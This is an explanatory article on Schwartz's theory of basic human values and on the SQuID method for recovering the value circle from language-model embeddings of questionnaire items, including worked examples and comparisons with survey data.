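# Measuring Schwartz's human values in language model embeddings and checking them against survey data

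## What are Schwartz's values, and what is a text embedding?

In 1992, the psychologist Shalom Schwartz set out the theory of basic human values, which describes what people find important in life. He proposed that people in every society recognise the same small set of values, such as security, achievement and benevolence, and that these values have a fixed order, which he drew as a circle. Compatible values are next to each other on this value circle, and conflicting values are on opposite sides. Researchers have since collected answers to his questionnaires in more than eighty countries.

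A text embedding is a list of numbers that a language model uses to represent a piece of text. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, so a computer can compare meanings with arithmetic. In *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*, Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2025) turned the 57 statements of Schwartz's current questionnaire into embeddings and recovered much of the value circle from the wording alone.

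### The theory

*Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) defines a basic value as a goal that holds across situations, varies in importance, and guides the life of a person or a group. Values are broader than opinions or habits, so someone who values security cares about it at work, at home and when voting. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) derives all basic values from three needs present in every society, so Schwartz expects every culture to recognise them. These needs are the biological needs of individuals, the need to coordinate with other people, and the need of groups to survive and do well.

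Schwartz's 1992 theory had ten values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. Benevolence is concern for the people one deals with often, while universalism is concern for all people and for nature.

The circular order rests on the claim that some pairs of goals are easy to pursue in the same act, while others conflict. Defying an authority, for example, serves self-direction and stimulation but goes against conformity, so Schwartz put self-direction next to stimulation and far from conformity. Applying this reasoning to all ten values gives four higher-order groups in two opposing pairs. Openness to change (new ideas, new experiences) opposes conservation (order, self-restriction, keeping things as they are), and self-enhancement (one's own success and power) opposes self-transcendence (the welfare of others).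 Schwartz and colleagues add two further contrasts that cut across the circle. One is whether a value concerns outcomes for oneself or for other people or institutions, and the other is whether it expresses growth or protects the self against anxiety and threat.

Schwartz compared the circle to the colour wheel, where red shades into orange with no natural border. On that view, dividing it into ten values is a matter of convenience, and in 1992 he called his own division arbitrary. The 2012 paper identified 19 narrower values, partly by definition and partly by looking for clusters in the maps of 344 older samples. These finer distinctions can be useful. For example, the old security value combined concern for one's own safety with concern for the stability of society. When researchers in Italy, Spain and Germany separated the two, societal security strongly predicted the belief that immigration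 has bad consequences, but personal security did not.

The 19 value dimensions are listed below in their order around the circle, so the last is next to the first.

| Value dimension | Goal | Higher-order group |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction–thought | Freedom to form one's own ideas | Openness to change |
| Self-direction–action | Freedom to decide what one does | Openness to change |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and change | Openness to change |
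| Hedonism | Pleasure | Between openness and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Success by social standards | Self-enhancement |
| Power–dominance | Control over people | Self-enhancement |
| Power–resources | Control over material and social resources | Self-enhancement |
| Face | A good public image, no humiliation | Between self-enhancement and conservation |
| Security–personal | Safety in one's own surroundings | Conservation |
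| Security–societal | Stability of the wider society | Conservation |
| Tradition | Keeping cultural, family or religious customs | Conservation |
| Conformity–rules | Obeying laws and formal obligations | Conservation |
| Conformity–interpersonal | Not upsetting other people | Conservation |
| Humility | Seeing oneself as a small part of things | Between conservation and self-transcendence |
| Universalism–nature | Protecting the natural environment | Self-transcendence |
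| Universalism–concern | Equality and justice for everyone | Self-transcendence |
| Universalism–tolerance | Understanding people unlike oneself | Self-transcendence |
| Benevolence–caring | Devotion to those close to one | Self-transcendence |
| Benevolence–dependability | Being someone they can rely on | Self-transcendence |

### The questionnaire

The Revised Portrait Value Questionnaire (PVQ-RR) measures the 19 value dimensions with 57 statements, called items, three for each dimension. Each item is a single sentence about an imaginary person. One hedonism item reads "It is important to her to have a good time", and an item for societal security describes someone who wants a secure and stable country. In languages with gendered pronouns, men receive a version with male pronouns and women receive one with female pronouns.

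Respondents rate how much the person described in the item is like them, from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). All but the two lowest steps express some degree of likeness, because most people find most values at least somewhat attractive and the scale needs finer steps where the answers fall. The questionnaire never uses the word "values". Schwartz's earlier survey asked people to rate abstract nouns such as "equality" or "wealth", which worked less well with adolescents and people who had little schooling.

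A respondent's raw score for that value is the average of the three ratings. For many purposes, researchers then centre the score by subtracting the respondent's own average over all 57 items. A centred score of +0.5 on tradition means that this person rates tradition half a point above their own usual level. Schwartz justifies centring by arguing that people act on trade-offs between values, so their conduct depends on how tradition compares with the other things they care about. The resulting order of importance, for one person or for a group's average, gives the value priorities.

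### From ratings to a map

Researchers also use the same ratings to build the value circle. They look at which values rise and fall together from one person to the next, a pattern called value structure. The invented scores below, for six people and four value dimensions, show the procedure.

| Person | Stimulation | Self-direction–action | Security–societal | Tradition | Own average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
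| A | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| B | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| E | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| F | 3 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 4 |

Researchers compare two columns by computing their Pearson correlation, a number between −1 and +1. It is positive if people who score above average in one column tend to score above average in the other, and negative if they tend to score below average in the other. Researchers compute one correlation for each pair of columns, using either the raw scores or the scores after subtracting each person's own average from their row.

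| Pair | Raw scores | Centred scores |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulation and self-direction–action | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Security–societal and tradition | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Self-direction–action and security–societal | 0.25 | −0.50 |
| Stimulation and tradition | −0.38 | −0.83 |
| Stimulation and security–societal | −0.18 | −0.87 |
| Self-direction–action and tradition | −0.18 | −0.87 |

Centring has turned one positive correlation negative and made the already negative ones more negative. Persons A and D give higher ratings on average than persons B and E (5 against 3), which makes the four columns of uncentred ratings look more alike than they are. But part of the shift arises because each person's centred scores must add up to zero, so a high score forces others down. This pushes the average correlation to around −1/3 with four values but only about −1/18 with 19, so the small example exaggerates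 the effect.

Psychologists disagree about what centring removes. One view is that a high personal average reflects a habit of agreeing with whatever the questionnaire presents. Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, argue that it can also reflect a real difference, since some people may be more guided by values than others. They found that centring had a modest effect on the map, giving rounder configurations with a better fit. The choice can matter more for correlations with other traits. They cite a meta-analysis of 60 studies in which power correlated −0.57 with the personality trait agreeableness when the ratings were centred and −0.25 when they were not.

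The last step uses multidimensional scaling (MDS) to turn the table of correlations into a picture, called a value map here. MDS treats a high correlation as closeness and a low or negative one as distance, and arranges points on a plane so that their distances fit the correlations as well as possible. A program starts from some arrangement, measures the misfit (known as Stress), moves the points to reduce it, and stops when no further move helps. Value researchers typically use an ordinal version, which fits only the ranking of the distances. For the six centred correlations above, an arrangement can match the ranking exactly. Stimulation and self-direction–action form one close pair, security–societal and tradition form another, and the two pairs are on opposite sides of a slightly lopsided box. With 19 value dimensions, the arrangement has to fit 171 correlations at once. The method does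 not force the points into a ring, so a ring in the predicted order is evidence for the theory. The map has no natural top or left, since rotating or mirroring it leaves every distance unchanged.

A value map does not rank values by importance. In the invented data, all four values average exactly 4, yet the structure is strong. If everyone rated tradition one point lower, it would become the least important value in the group, but the correlations and the map would stay the same. Real data behave similarly. Borg, Hertel and Hermann found in *Age and Personal Values* that the circle stays largely the same across age groups while priorities shift.

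The pattern also need not hold for every individual. It summarises how ratings vary together across a population, and a particular person can care a great deal about two values from opposite sides of the circle. Coelho, Hanel and colleagues (2018), in *Mapping the Structure of Human Values through Conceptual Representations*, give the example of family doctors, who presumably need both achievement and benevolence to do well, so the two values might lie next to each other in a sample of such doctors. They also report that other researchers, using other methods, have found the circle in single people's rating profiles. But the map used as the standard for comparison with embeddings comes from correlations across people.

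### The human benchmark

That map comes from *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups* (Schwartz and Cieciuch, 2021; in print 2022). The study pooled answers to 32 language versions of the PVQ-RR, collected from 53,472 people between 2017 and 2020. The data came from researchers who had asked Schwartz for the questionnaire and shared their data in return, so most of the samples were convenience samples, many of them made up of young people. Samples ranged from 226 people in Romania to 6,867 in the United States, but the overall map weights all 49 groups equally.

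Schwartz and Cieciuch correlated centred ratings to make that map. Practice has varied on this, and Borg and Bardi note that Schwartz had recommended raw scores for MDS in 2009. In the notes to their 2021 paper, Schwartz and Cieciuch state that they used mean-centred values for the MDS analyses and raw values for everything else, and they identify the correlation matrix in supplementary Table S10 as the one behind the MDS. Pellert and colleagues took their human value map from this matrix, so the human side of their comparison excludes each respondent's general level of agreement.

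On the pooled map, all 19 value dimensions appeared in the predicted circular order. To see how far each group shared this order, Schwartz and Cieciuch rotated the group's own map onto the pooled one and computed a congruence coefficient for each axis. A coefficient of 1 means the patterns are identical, and they counted anything above 0.90 as a match. All 49 groups matched on the horizontal axis, which runs from social to personal values, and 40 matched on the vertical axis, which runs from growth to self-protection. Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines fell below 0.85 on the vertical axis. Agreement on that axis tended to be higher in more developed countries (a correlation of 0.48 with the Human Development Index).

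The perfect sequence supports the theory, but the predicted order already drew on results from questionnaires of the same family. The circle being tested was the version Schwartz published in 2016, after earlier rounds of data. The 2012 paper had placed universalism next to self-direction–thought, with benevolence further along towards conformity. The later circle seems to reverse these two, judging by the order in which Schwartz and Cieciuch list the values. The 2012 paper had already reported this reversed order in about half the samples that used an earlier portrait questionnaire. The theory's order has been least settled between humility and self-direction. The theory also does not predict the distances between values. On the pooled map the values were unevenly spaced, and societal security sat somewhat towards the centre because it correlated with universalism more than expected.

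Reliability was less even across the individual value dimensions. A standard measure is Cronbach's alpha, which is higher when the items in a scale correlate more strongly. Schwartz and Cieciuch set a threshold of 0.60 for scales of only three items. Fifteen of the 19 value dimensions passed it in at least 41 groups. Self-direction–thought passed in 35, achievement in 27, personal security in 16 and humility in four. Humility's average alpha was 0.47. It still appeared where the theory predicts, between conservation and self-transcendence, and Schwartz and Cieciuch suggest that its double character may make it impossible to measure with high internal consistency using similar items.

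Schwartz and Cieciuch also tested whether the values within each higher-order group are distinct from one another. The self-transcendence values were distinct in nearly all groups of respondents, and the openness and conservation values in more than four out of five. Achievement and the two power values were clearly distinct in fewer than half. To explain this, they found that two of the three items for a value often correlated more strongly with each other than with the third, and that those two were closer in wording or meaning. For example, having ambitions and being successful are closer to each other than to having others recognise one's achievements. This is a first sign, in purely human data, that the phrasing of items affects the correlations between them.

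Comparing cultures also requires the survey items to work the same way in each one. The items met this requirement for three of the four higher-order groups of values, well enough for researchers to compare how values relate to each other and to other traits. Self-enhancement, the fourth, came close after small corrections. Schwartz and Cieciuch could not justify comparing average scores between countries for any of the four. The survey data are therefore a much stronger benchmark for the structure of values than for their priorities, though they do show a rough common profile. In the median group of respondents, benevolence–caring was 0.79 points above a person's usual rating and power–dominance was 1.40 points below it. Achievement is right beside power–dominance on the circle but was 0.08 points above the usual rating, so neighbouring values can differ widely in importance.

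In a larger study, *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave the Chinese version of the questionnaire to 9,590 people aged 11 to 60. They also found that it measured the 19 value dimensions and the four groups consistently.

### Text as numbers

An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. For Linq-Embed-Mistral, the model with which Pellert and colleagues obtained their best results, the list has 4,096 entries, whether the text is one word or a paragraph. The model splits the text into short pieces, computes numbers for each piece based on the pieces around it, and condenses them into a single vector. Its developers trained it on large collections of paired texts, such as a question and a passage that answers it, so that texts that belong together get vectors pointing in similar directions and unrelated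 texts do not. The information lies in how one vector relates to others, and no single entry has a readable meaning such as "pleasure" or "country".

The usual measure of that relation is cosine similarity. For two vectors a and b, one multiplies them entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides by the lengths of both vectors:

cos(a, b) = Σ aⱼbⱼ / (√Σaⱼ² × √Σbⱼ²)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Schwartz and Cieciuch compared maps using the congruence coefficient, which is the same formula applied to coordinates.

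The Pearson correlation of two vectors is their cosine similarity after subtracting from each vector the average of its own entries. For example, the vectors (4, 5, 6) and (6, 5, 4) have a cosine similarity of 73/77, or about 0.95, because both consist of positive numbers of similar size. Subtracting the average, 5, from each gives (−1, 0, 1) and (1, 0, −1), whose cosine similarity is −1. In an actual embedding the entries usually average close to zero, so the two measures nearly coincide, but the example shows how a component that two vectors share can hide an opposition between them.

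An embedding gives each item a column of numbers, one per entry of the vector, just as a survey gives each item a column of ratings, one per respondent. Pellert and colleagues therefore replace the ratings with the vector's entries and analyse them in the same way, with correlations, a table of similarities and MDS. The parallel is one of format, since a rating is a person's judgement about themselves, whereas an entry in a vector is a by-product of training on text. Pellert and colleagues call treating embeddings as ratings a working hypothesis.

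### Embedding models and chat models

Most people know language models as chat models, such as ChatGPT or Claude, which developers train to converse and follow instructions. A chat model produces text one piece at a time, usually with some randomness, so the same question can get different answers. One can give it the PVQ-RR and ask for ratings. *Assessing the Alignment of Large Language Models With Human Values* (2024) describes an early attempt, made in August 2023 with four chat models. The researchers told each model that its creators had designed it to have a certain personality style, asked it ten times how well each item fitted that style, and averaged the answers. This gave a profile of scores that they could compare with human averages. The scores depended on what the model wrote and on the role the instructions had given it.

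An embedding model turns a text into a vector, so there is no written reply to interpret. The vector for a given text is the same each time, apart from tiny rounding differences. Running the model also takes little computing power. Pellert and colleagues embedded all 57 items in under 20 minutes on an ordinary laptop from 2018. An embedding model can be built from a text-generating model. Linq-Embed-Mistral, which has about seven billion adjustable numbers, started as a text-generating model from the French company Mistral, and Linq-Embed-Mistral's developers trained it further to produce vectors instead of sentences.

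A chat model's ratings can rank benevolence above power, or the reverse. The vector for the hedonism item, a sentence about having a good time, lies near the vectors for sentences about excitement and far from those for sentences about obeying rules, but no number in it corresponds to "very much like me". Embeddings of the items can therefore yield a value structure, but measuring value priorities requires a person or a model to rate the items.

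## How are value dimensions extracted from the embeddings of questionnaire items?

An embedding model gives each of the 57 items in the PVQ-RR its own vector. To draw a value map, researchers have to turn these vectors into 19 value dimensions, some of which must be opposites. Untreated embeddings almost never produce opposites. Pellert and colleagues, who published their method at the computational linguistics conference EACL in March 2026, solve this with a few averages and one subtraction, which they call Survey and Questionnaire Item Embeddings Differentials (SQuID). The subtraction makes some similarities negative whatever the items are about, so the evidence lies in which pairs become negative.

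### The procedure

1. Embed each of the 57 items twice, once with female and once with male pronouns.
2. Average the two vectors of each item, to reduce any effect of gendered wording.
3. Average the 57 item vectors to get a single "questionnaire embedding", and subtract it from every item vector.
4. Average the three resulting vectors that belong to each value dimension, which leaves 19 vectors.
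5. Compute the Pearson correlation for every pair of the 19 vectors, which gives 171 correlations.

Step 3 is SQuID. If yᵢ is the vector of item i, SQuID replaces it with

dᵢ = yᵢ − ȳ, where ȳ = (y₁ + y₂ + … + y₅₇) / 57

MDS then turns the 171 correlations into a value map, as it does with correlations from a survey.

Averaging the three item vectors for each value dimension serves the same purpose as averaging a respondent's three ratings. An item's vector depends on its wording as well as the value it describes, and averaging three differently worded items keeps what they have in common. If the item-specific parts are unrelated and equally long, their average is 1/√3, or about 58%, as long as each one. Because every value dimension has exactly three items, steps 3 and 4 give the same result in either order.

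Pellert and colleagues ran the procedure with five models: Linq-Embed-Mistral, an embedding model from Google's Gemini family, two smaller general-purpose models (jina-embeddings-v3 and KaLM), and mpnet-personality, which other researchers had trained on personality items. For models that accept an instruction along with the text, they supplied the questionnaire's opening instructions, which ask respondents to think about how much each person is like them. The subtraction needs only the vectors a model outputs, so it works with any embedding model and requires no further training.

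### Coordinates in place of respondents

The procedure treats each coordinate of the vectors as a respondent who rated every item. This is enough to compute correlations, but the individual coordinates are arbitrary. Rotating the whole vector space would change every entry of every vector but leave all the cosine similarities the same, so the information is in the angles between whole vectors. This weakens one argument for the analogy between coordinates and respondents. The philosopher Nelson Goodman objected in 1972 that calling two things similar means little until one specifies in what respect. Pellert and colleagues answer that each coordinate supplies a respect, as each human rater would. But a rotation would replace all 4,096 respects with different ones and give the same similarities.

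Respondents are also a sample from a population, so a second sample would give slightly different correlations. Statisticians can use the number of respondents to estimate how much they would differ. In *semanticfa*, a paper about a software package for analysing item embeddings, Yanitski and Westbury (2026) point out that embeddings involve no such sampling, because the items and the model determine every similarity. Researchers therefore cannot run the many standard tests of fit that need a sample size, and they cannot use the number of coordinates (4,096) in its place.

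Unlike adding respondents, adding coordinates does not always help. Yanitski and Westbury grouped 50 personality items using different numbers of leading coordinates and compared the groups with the five traits the items were written to measure. On a scale where 1 means identical groupings, agreement was 0.70 with the first 1,431 coordinates and 0.45 with all 4,096. They chose 1,431 partly because it gave high agreement, and agreement rose and fell irregularly as the number of coordinates changed, so the exact figure means little.

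### Why raw embeddings show almost no opposition

Cosine similarities between sentence embeddings rarely fall below zero. Yanitski and Westbury compared all 1,225 pairs of their 50 personality items with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, and the similarities ranged from 0.39 to 0.94. "I am the life of the party" and "I don't talk a lot" had a similarity of 0.63, although people who agree with one tend to disagree with the other. Pellert and colleagues had the same problem with the raw vectors of the PVQ-RR.

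They attribute it to general features of language that nearly all sentences share. Questionnaire items share even more. Every PVQ-RR item is a short sentence about what is important to some person, and most of the wording repeats from item to item. These shared features move the vectors in a common direction. In Yanitski and Westbury's data, a single component common to all the items accounted for 59% of the total variation in the similarity matrix.

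Opposite statements also tend to share a topic. Yanitski and Westbury cite an example from Hommel and Arslan (2025), who used a popular embedding model to compare "I am the life of the party" with two other items. The similarity was 0.35 with its opposite, "I keep in the background", and 0.32 with the compatible "I make friends easily". All three items are about social life, and this shared topic affected the similarities more than the direction of the claim did.

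The PVQ-RR has no reverse-keyed items, which are items worded so that agreement indicates less of the trait. Each of its items describes something a person finds important. Schwartz claims that some of these goals, such as wealth and equality, are hard to pursue together, but caring about one does not contradict caring about the other in the way that talking a lot contradicts not talking. To reproduce the value circle, the embeddings therefore need to place sentences about conflicting goals further apart than sentences about compatible ones, which does not require the model to handle negation.

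### The subtraction in a small example

Suppose a model's embeddings had only three coordinates and four values had the invented vectors below. Their average is (10, 0, 0).

| Value | Raw vector | After subtracting the average |
|---|---|---|
| Achievement | (10, 2, 1) | (0, 2, 1) |
| Power | (10, 2, −1) | (0, 2, −1) |
| Benevolence | (10, −2, 1) | (0, −2, 1) |
| Universalism | (10, −2, −1) | (0, −2, −1) |

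The large first coordinate represents what the four descriptions have in common. The second separates self-interest from concern for others, and the third represents some smaller difference. Each raw vector has a squared length of 105. The dot product of achievement and universalism is 100 − 4 − 1 = 95, so their cosine similarity is 95/105, or 0.90. After the subtraction, the dot product is −4 − 1 = −5 and each squared length is 5, so the similarity is −1.

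| Pair | Raw similarity | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Achievement and power | 0.98 | 0.6 |
| Benevolence and universalism | 0.98 | 0.6 |
| Achievement and benevolence | 0.92 | −0.6 |
| Power and universalism | 0.92 | −0.6 |
| Achievement and universalism | 0.90 | −1 |
| Power and benevolence | 0.90 | −1 |

The raw similarities already showed the contrast between the two pairs of values, but they all fell between 0.90 and 0.98. Subtracting the average embedding spreads them over most of the possible range.

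The six pairs rank the same in both columns. Pellert and colleagues use ordinal MDS, which fits only this ranking, so the map of these four values would look the same with or without SQuID. In real questionnaires, some items are closer to the average than others, which raises their raw similarity to all other items. Subtracting the average removes this effect and can change the ranking. How much this improves an ordinal map therefore depends on how unevenly the common component is spread across items, which the appearance of negative similarities does not measure.

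### What the subtraction guarantees

Deviations from an average always add up to zero. For k items, the vectors d₁, …, dₖ therefore sum to zero, and so does the squared length of their sum. Multiplying this out gives

0 = Σ|dᵢ|² + Σ dᵢ·dⱼ

where the second sum runs over all ordered pairs of different items. If all the vectors have the same length L, the first sum is kL². The second has k(k − 1) terms, each equal to L² times a cosine similarity. The average similarity must then be

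−kL² / (k(k − 1)L²) = −1/(k − 1)

In the example, the similarities of achievement with the other three values are 0.6, −0.6 and −1, which average −1/3. For 57 items, the formula gives −1/56, or about −0.02. Real vectors differ in length, so the average similarity can deviate from these numbers. But every item whose embedding differs from the average embedding still has a negative similarity with at least one other item, because its centered vector equals minus the sum of all the others. Pearson correlations follow the same rule.

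A questionnaire about a single subject shows what this means. Imagine four items about helping: giving friends money, giving friends time, giving strangers money, and giving strangers time. A model might give them nearly identical vectors:

| Item | Raw vector | After subtracting the average |
|---|---|---|
| Giving friends money | (10, 0.2, 0.1) | (0, 0.2, 0.1) |
| Giving friends time | (10, 0.2, −0.1) | (0, 0.2, −0.1) |
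| Giving strangers money | (10, −0.2, 0.1) | (0, −0.2, 0.1) |
| Giving strangers time | (10, −0.2, −0.1) | (0, −0.2, −0.1) |

All the raw similarities are at least 0.999. After the subtraction they are 0.6, −0.6 and −1, the same as for the four values. Giving friends money and giving strangers time are now perfect opposites, although a generous person may well do both. The remaining vectors are ten times shorter than in the first example, so their length would tell the two examples apart, but cosine similarity and Pearson correlation don't depend on length.

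The SQuID similarity between two items also depends on which other items are in the questionnaire. Achievement and power have a similarity of 0.6 when the questionnaire also includes benevolence and universalism. If it included only achievement and power, the average would be (10, 2, 0), the two remainders would be (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, −1), and their similarity would be −1.

The guarantee does not extend to large negative correlations, however. Suppose that the vectors of the 57 items reflected only which three items belong to the same value dimension, with a similarity of 0.6 within each trio and no broader pattern. The formula would then put every other pair of items at about −0.04. A large negative correlation between two value dimensions requires a broader division of the questionnaire, such as one between self-interest and concern for others. The algebra does not show whether that division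 is a conflict of goals or something else, such as a difference in topic or tone. To find out, researchers have to check whether the negatively correlated pairs are also opposed in people's answers.

### The same step in human surveys

Human ratings have a milder form of the same problem. In six samples of people who had filled out earlier Schwartz questionnaires, Borg and Bardi found that between 76% and 100% of the raw correlations among the ten original values were positive. In a sample of 327 British psychology students, no two values correlated negatively, not even those on opposite sides of the circle.

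Researchers commonly centre survey ratings by subtracting each respondent's mean rating from their answers. SQuID does the same to embeddings, with coordinates in place of respondents. It subtracts the questionnaire embedding, whose entry j is the average of coordinate j over the 57 items, from each item's embedding. Pellert and colleagues instead cite earlier work that added and subtracted word vectors as their inspiration. The human value map they compare with also comes from centred ratings, so the numbers on both sides of the comparison sum to zero across items, for each respondent or each coordinate.

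Schwartz's scoring manual, *Coding and analyzing PVQ-RR data (instructions for the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire)* (2016), specifies which types of analysis should use centred scores and which should not. Besides Schwartz's argument from trade-offs, Rudnev (2021) gives a conceptual reason for centring in *Caveats of non-ipsatization of basic values*, arguing that it is tied to the definition of values. ("Ipsatization" is a technical term for such corrections.) Researchers have interpreted the component that centring removes as a habit of agreeing, a wish to look good, or mere nuisance. In a simulation, Rudnev found that centring could give more accurate value scores, depending on the nature of that component.

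Borg and Bardi are more reluctant to discard a person's average value rating. In European survey data from 54,673 people, this average correlated 0.22 with having a sense of direction in life and 0.24 with feeling positive about oneself. These correlations are modest, but they suggest that the average reflects more than a habit of ticking high numbers. Borg and Bardi recommend that researchers at least consider analysing the raw ratings.

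They also tested whether the value circle depends on centring, using unfolding, a method that places people and values in one space so that people are close to the values they rate highly. With raw ratings from five samples, they needed three dimensions to get an interpretable picture. The values lay almost entirely in a plane within that space, in roughly the order of Schwartz's circle. People's distance from the plane correlated strongly with their average rating (−0.76 to −0.87). In these samples, the circle was therefore present before centring, and the average rating took up a separate direction. One could look for the same pattern in raw embeddings by checking whether the value dimensions form a circle at right angles to the component they share.

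SQuID discards the average of the 57 value items. This average contains what Pellert and colleagues describe as unneeded information about language in general, but also the items' common subject, which is what a person finds important. Removing this subject affects a value map little, because the map shows contrasts between values. If a questionnaire measured only one trait, discarding the average would remove much of that trait.

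### Other ways to get negative similarities

Other researchers first encountered the problem in personality questionnaires, where reverse-keyed items make it especially visible. Guenole and colleagues (2025) multiplied the vector of each reverse-keyed item by −1, imitating how psychologists reverse the item's score. The method uses a scoring key to identify reverse-keyed items, so it can't help with the PVQ-RR, which has no such items. Yanitski and Westbury also object to the analogy because reversing a score flips the rating scale without changing the item's content. Multiplying a vector by −1 reverses everything in it, including the features that all sentences share, so the result points away from the topic as a whole. In the original tests, flipping signs helped recover the intended structure of one personality questionnaire, but in another it did worse than the alternatives and consistently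 missed one of the six traits.

Pellert and colleagues report that Wulff and Mata (2025) instead ignored the sign of correlations when they trained mpnet-personality on 200,000 pairs of personality items. Strong negative correlations therefore counted as evidence of relatedness, just like strong positive ones. This suits Wulff and Mata's purpose of finding questionnaires that overlap, but it would not work for a value circle, because values on opposite sides would count as closely related.

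Hommel and Arslan tried to train a model to recognize opposition directly. They used about 570,000 sentence pairs that people had labelled by whether one sentence implies the other, contradicts it, or does neither. They trained the model to give contradictory sentences dissimilar vectors by setting negative targets for those pairs, then trained it further on correlations from surveys. The final model still predicted positive correlations for 67% of item pairs, compared with 59% in people's answers. After correcting for sampling error, its predictions correlated 0.84 with the observed correlations between whole scales, but only 0.59 with those between single items.

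A related approach gives a model two sentences together, rather than turning each into a separate vector. The model estimates the probabilities that one sentence implies or contradicts the other. Subtracting the probability of contradiction from the probability of implication gives a score between −1 and 1. For "I am the life of the party" and "I don't talk a lot", the score was −1.00. This approach may be less useful for values, because statements about wanting wealth and wanting equality can both be true of the same person.

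Jung and Seo (2025) rewrote reverse-keyed items in positive form before embedding them, so that "I don't talk a lot" became "I talk a lot". They acknowledged that this may alter what the items mean.

SQuID is simpler to apply than these methods because it needs no scoring key, labelled sentences or rewriting. However, its negative correlations come from subtracting the questionnaire's average embedding, so they are not direct evidence of which statements conflict.

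### Wider ranges on personality questionnaires

To test whether SQuID works beyond values, Pellert and colleagues applied it to three personality questionnaires. The International Personality Item Pool (IPIP) and the Big Five Inventory-2 (BFI-2) both measure the Big Five traits (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness), while the HEXACO inventory measures six traits. For each of five models, they computed the range of the correlations between items, from lowest to highest, before and after the subtraction. The range grew by an average of 261.5% for the IPIP, 207.2% for the BFI-2 and 147.9% for the HEXACO.

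The results for the IPIP varied widely between models:

| Model | Raw range | Range after SQuID | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| KaLM | 0.14 | 1.19 | 724% |
| Linq-Embed-Mistral | 0.23 | 0.92 | 304% |
| Gemini | 0.35 | 0.92 | 162% |
| jina-embeddings-v3 | 0.66 | 1.30 | 96% |
| mpnet-personality | 0.82 | 1.00 | 21% |

The average owes much to KaLM, whose raw range was tiny. Without it, the average gain would be about 146%.

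A wider range would appear even in meaningless data, so it is not enough to support Pellert and colleagues' interpretation that the embeddings capture both similarity and opposition. Suppose every vector consists of a common part, which makes up a share s of its squared length, and a random part. The raw similarity of two items is then s + (1 − s)ρ, where ρ is the similarity of their random parts. Subtracting the average removes most of the common part and leaves approximately ρ, so the range grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − s). If the common part makes up 90%, the range becomes ten times as wide, a gain of 900%, even though all the resulting similarities are noise.

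The gain thus measures how much the items had in common before the subtraction. In the two invented questionnaires above, the range grows 21-fold for the four values and about 2,000-fold for the four items about helping, so the gain is larger where the opposites are less meaningful. The range also depends on only two pairs of items, the most similar and the least similar. Checking whether the right pairs have moved apart requires comparing the similarities with people's answers. Pellert and colleagues did this for values but not for these three questionnaires.

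### A test against 874,434 respondents

In October 2026, Yanitski and Westbury compared the text similarity of personality items with the correlation between people's answers to them. They used all 1,225 pairs from a questionnaire of 50 IPIP items, ten for each of the Big Five. Of the 50 items, 18 are reverse-keyed. The answers came from a public website where 874,434 people had rated all the items from 1 to 5.

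The two correlated at 0.46 without any correction for missing negatives. Repeatedly resampling the 50 items gave a 95% interval from 0.34 to 0.58. The agreement fails for some types of pairs.

| Type of pair | Number of pairs | Average text similarity | Average correlation of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same trait, keyed alike | 115 | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| Same trait, one item reverse-keyed | 110 | 0.58 | −0.34 |
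| Different traits | 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.02 |

People answered the opposite-keyed items of a trait in opposite ways, but the embeddings of these items were about as far apart as those of items on unrelated traits. Lowering all the similarities by the same amount would make many of them negative, but opposed pairs would still be about as similar as unrelated pairs. SQuID's adjustment varies between pairs, but it depends only on how each item relates to the average, and no part of it deals specifically with contradiction.

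Yanitski and Westbury then tested SQuID, sign-flipping and the model that scores contradictions. They compared each with the raw human answers and with the answers after reversing the scores of the 18 reverse-keyed items, so that all items of a trait are scored in the same direction. They also ran a factor analysis, which reduces a table of correlations to a few underlying dimensions, and checked how well the resulting groups of items matched the Big Five.

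| Method | Correlation with raw answers | Correlation with reverse-scored answers | Match of item groups with the Big Five (1 = identical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw cosine similarity | 0.456 | 0.434 | 0.527 |
| Sign-flipping | 0.444 | 0.137 | 0.527 |
| SQuID | 0.490 | 0.567 | 0.391 |
| Contradiction scores | 0.561 | 0.063 | 0.548 |

SQuID roughly doubled the range of the similarities, from between 0.39 and 0.94 to between −0.27 and 0.83. Their correlation with the raw answers rose only from 0.456 to 0.490, a difference that Yanitski and Westbury consider too small to interpret from one set of 50 items. Sign-flipping produced an even wider range, from −0.78 to 0.94, but the resulting similarities matched people's answers less well than the unadjusted ones did.

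SQuID agreed better with the reverse-scored answers than with the raw ones, even though it doesn't use the scoring key. Reverse-scoring removes the oppositions within a trait, so this suggests that SQuID's similarities mainly reflect which trait an item is about. The contradiction scores, by contrast, agreed best with the raw answers, in which the direction of a statement matters, and hardly at all with the reverse-scored ones. On this evidence, the negative similarities that SQuID creates tend to separate different subjects much more than they separate a statement from its opposite.

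Factor analysis worked less well with SQuID than with untreated similarities. Yanitski and Westbury report that the Kaiser–Meyer–Olkin measure, which runs from 0 to 1 and indicates how suitable a table of correlations is for factor analysis, was 0.971 for the untreated similarities and 0.022 after SQuID. They suggest that the subtraction removes the common variation that factor analysis relies on. After the subtraction, the 50 vectors also sum to zero, so once 48 of them are held constant, the remaining two can only move in exactly opposite directions. Their partial correlation is therefore −1, whatever the items are about, and large partial correlations push the measure towards zero. The low value is a reason to avoid ordinary factor analysis after SQuID, as Yanitski and Westbury advise, but it does not show that the individual similarities are wrong. MDS does not use partial correlations,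 so the value map does not have this problem.

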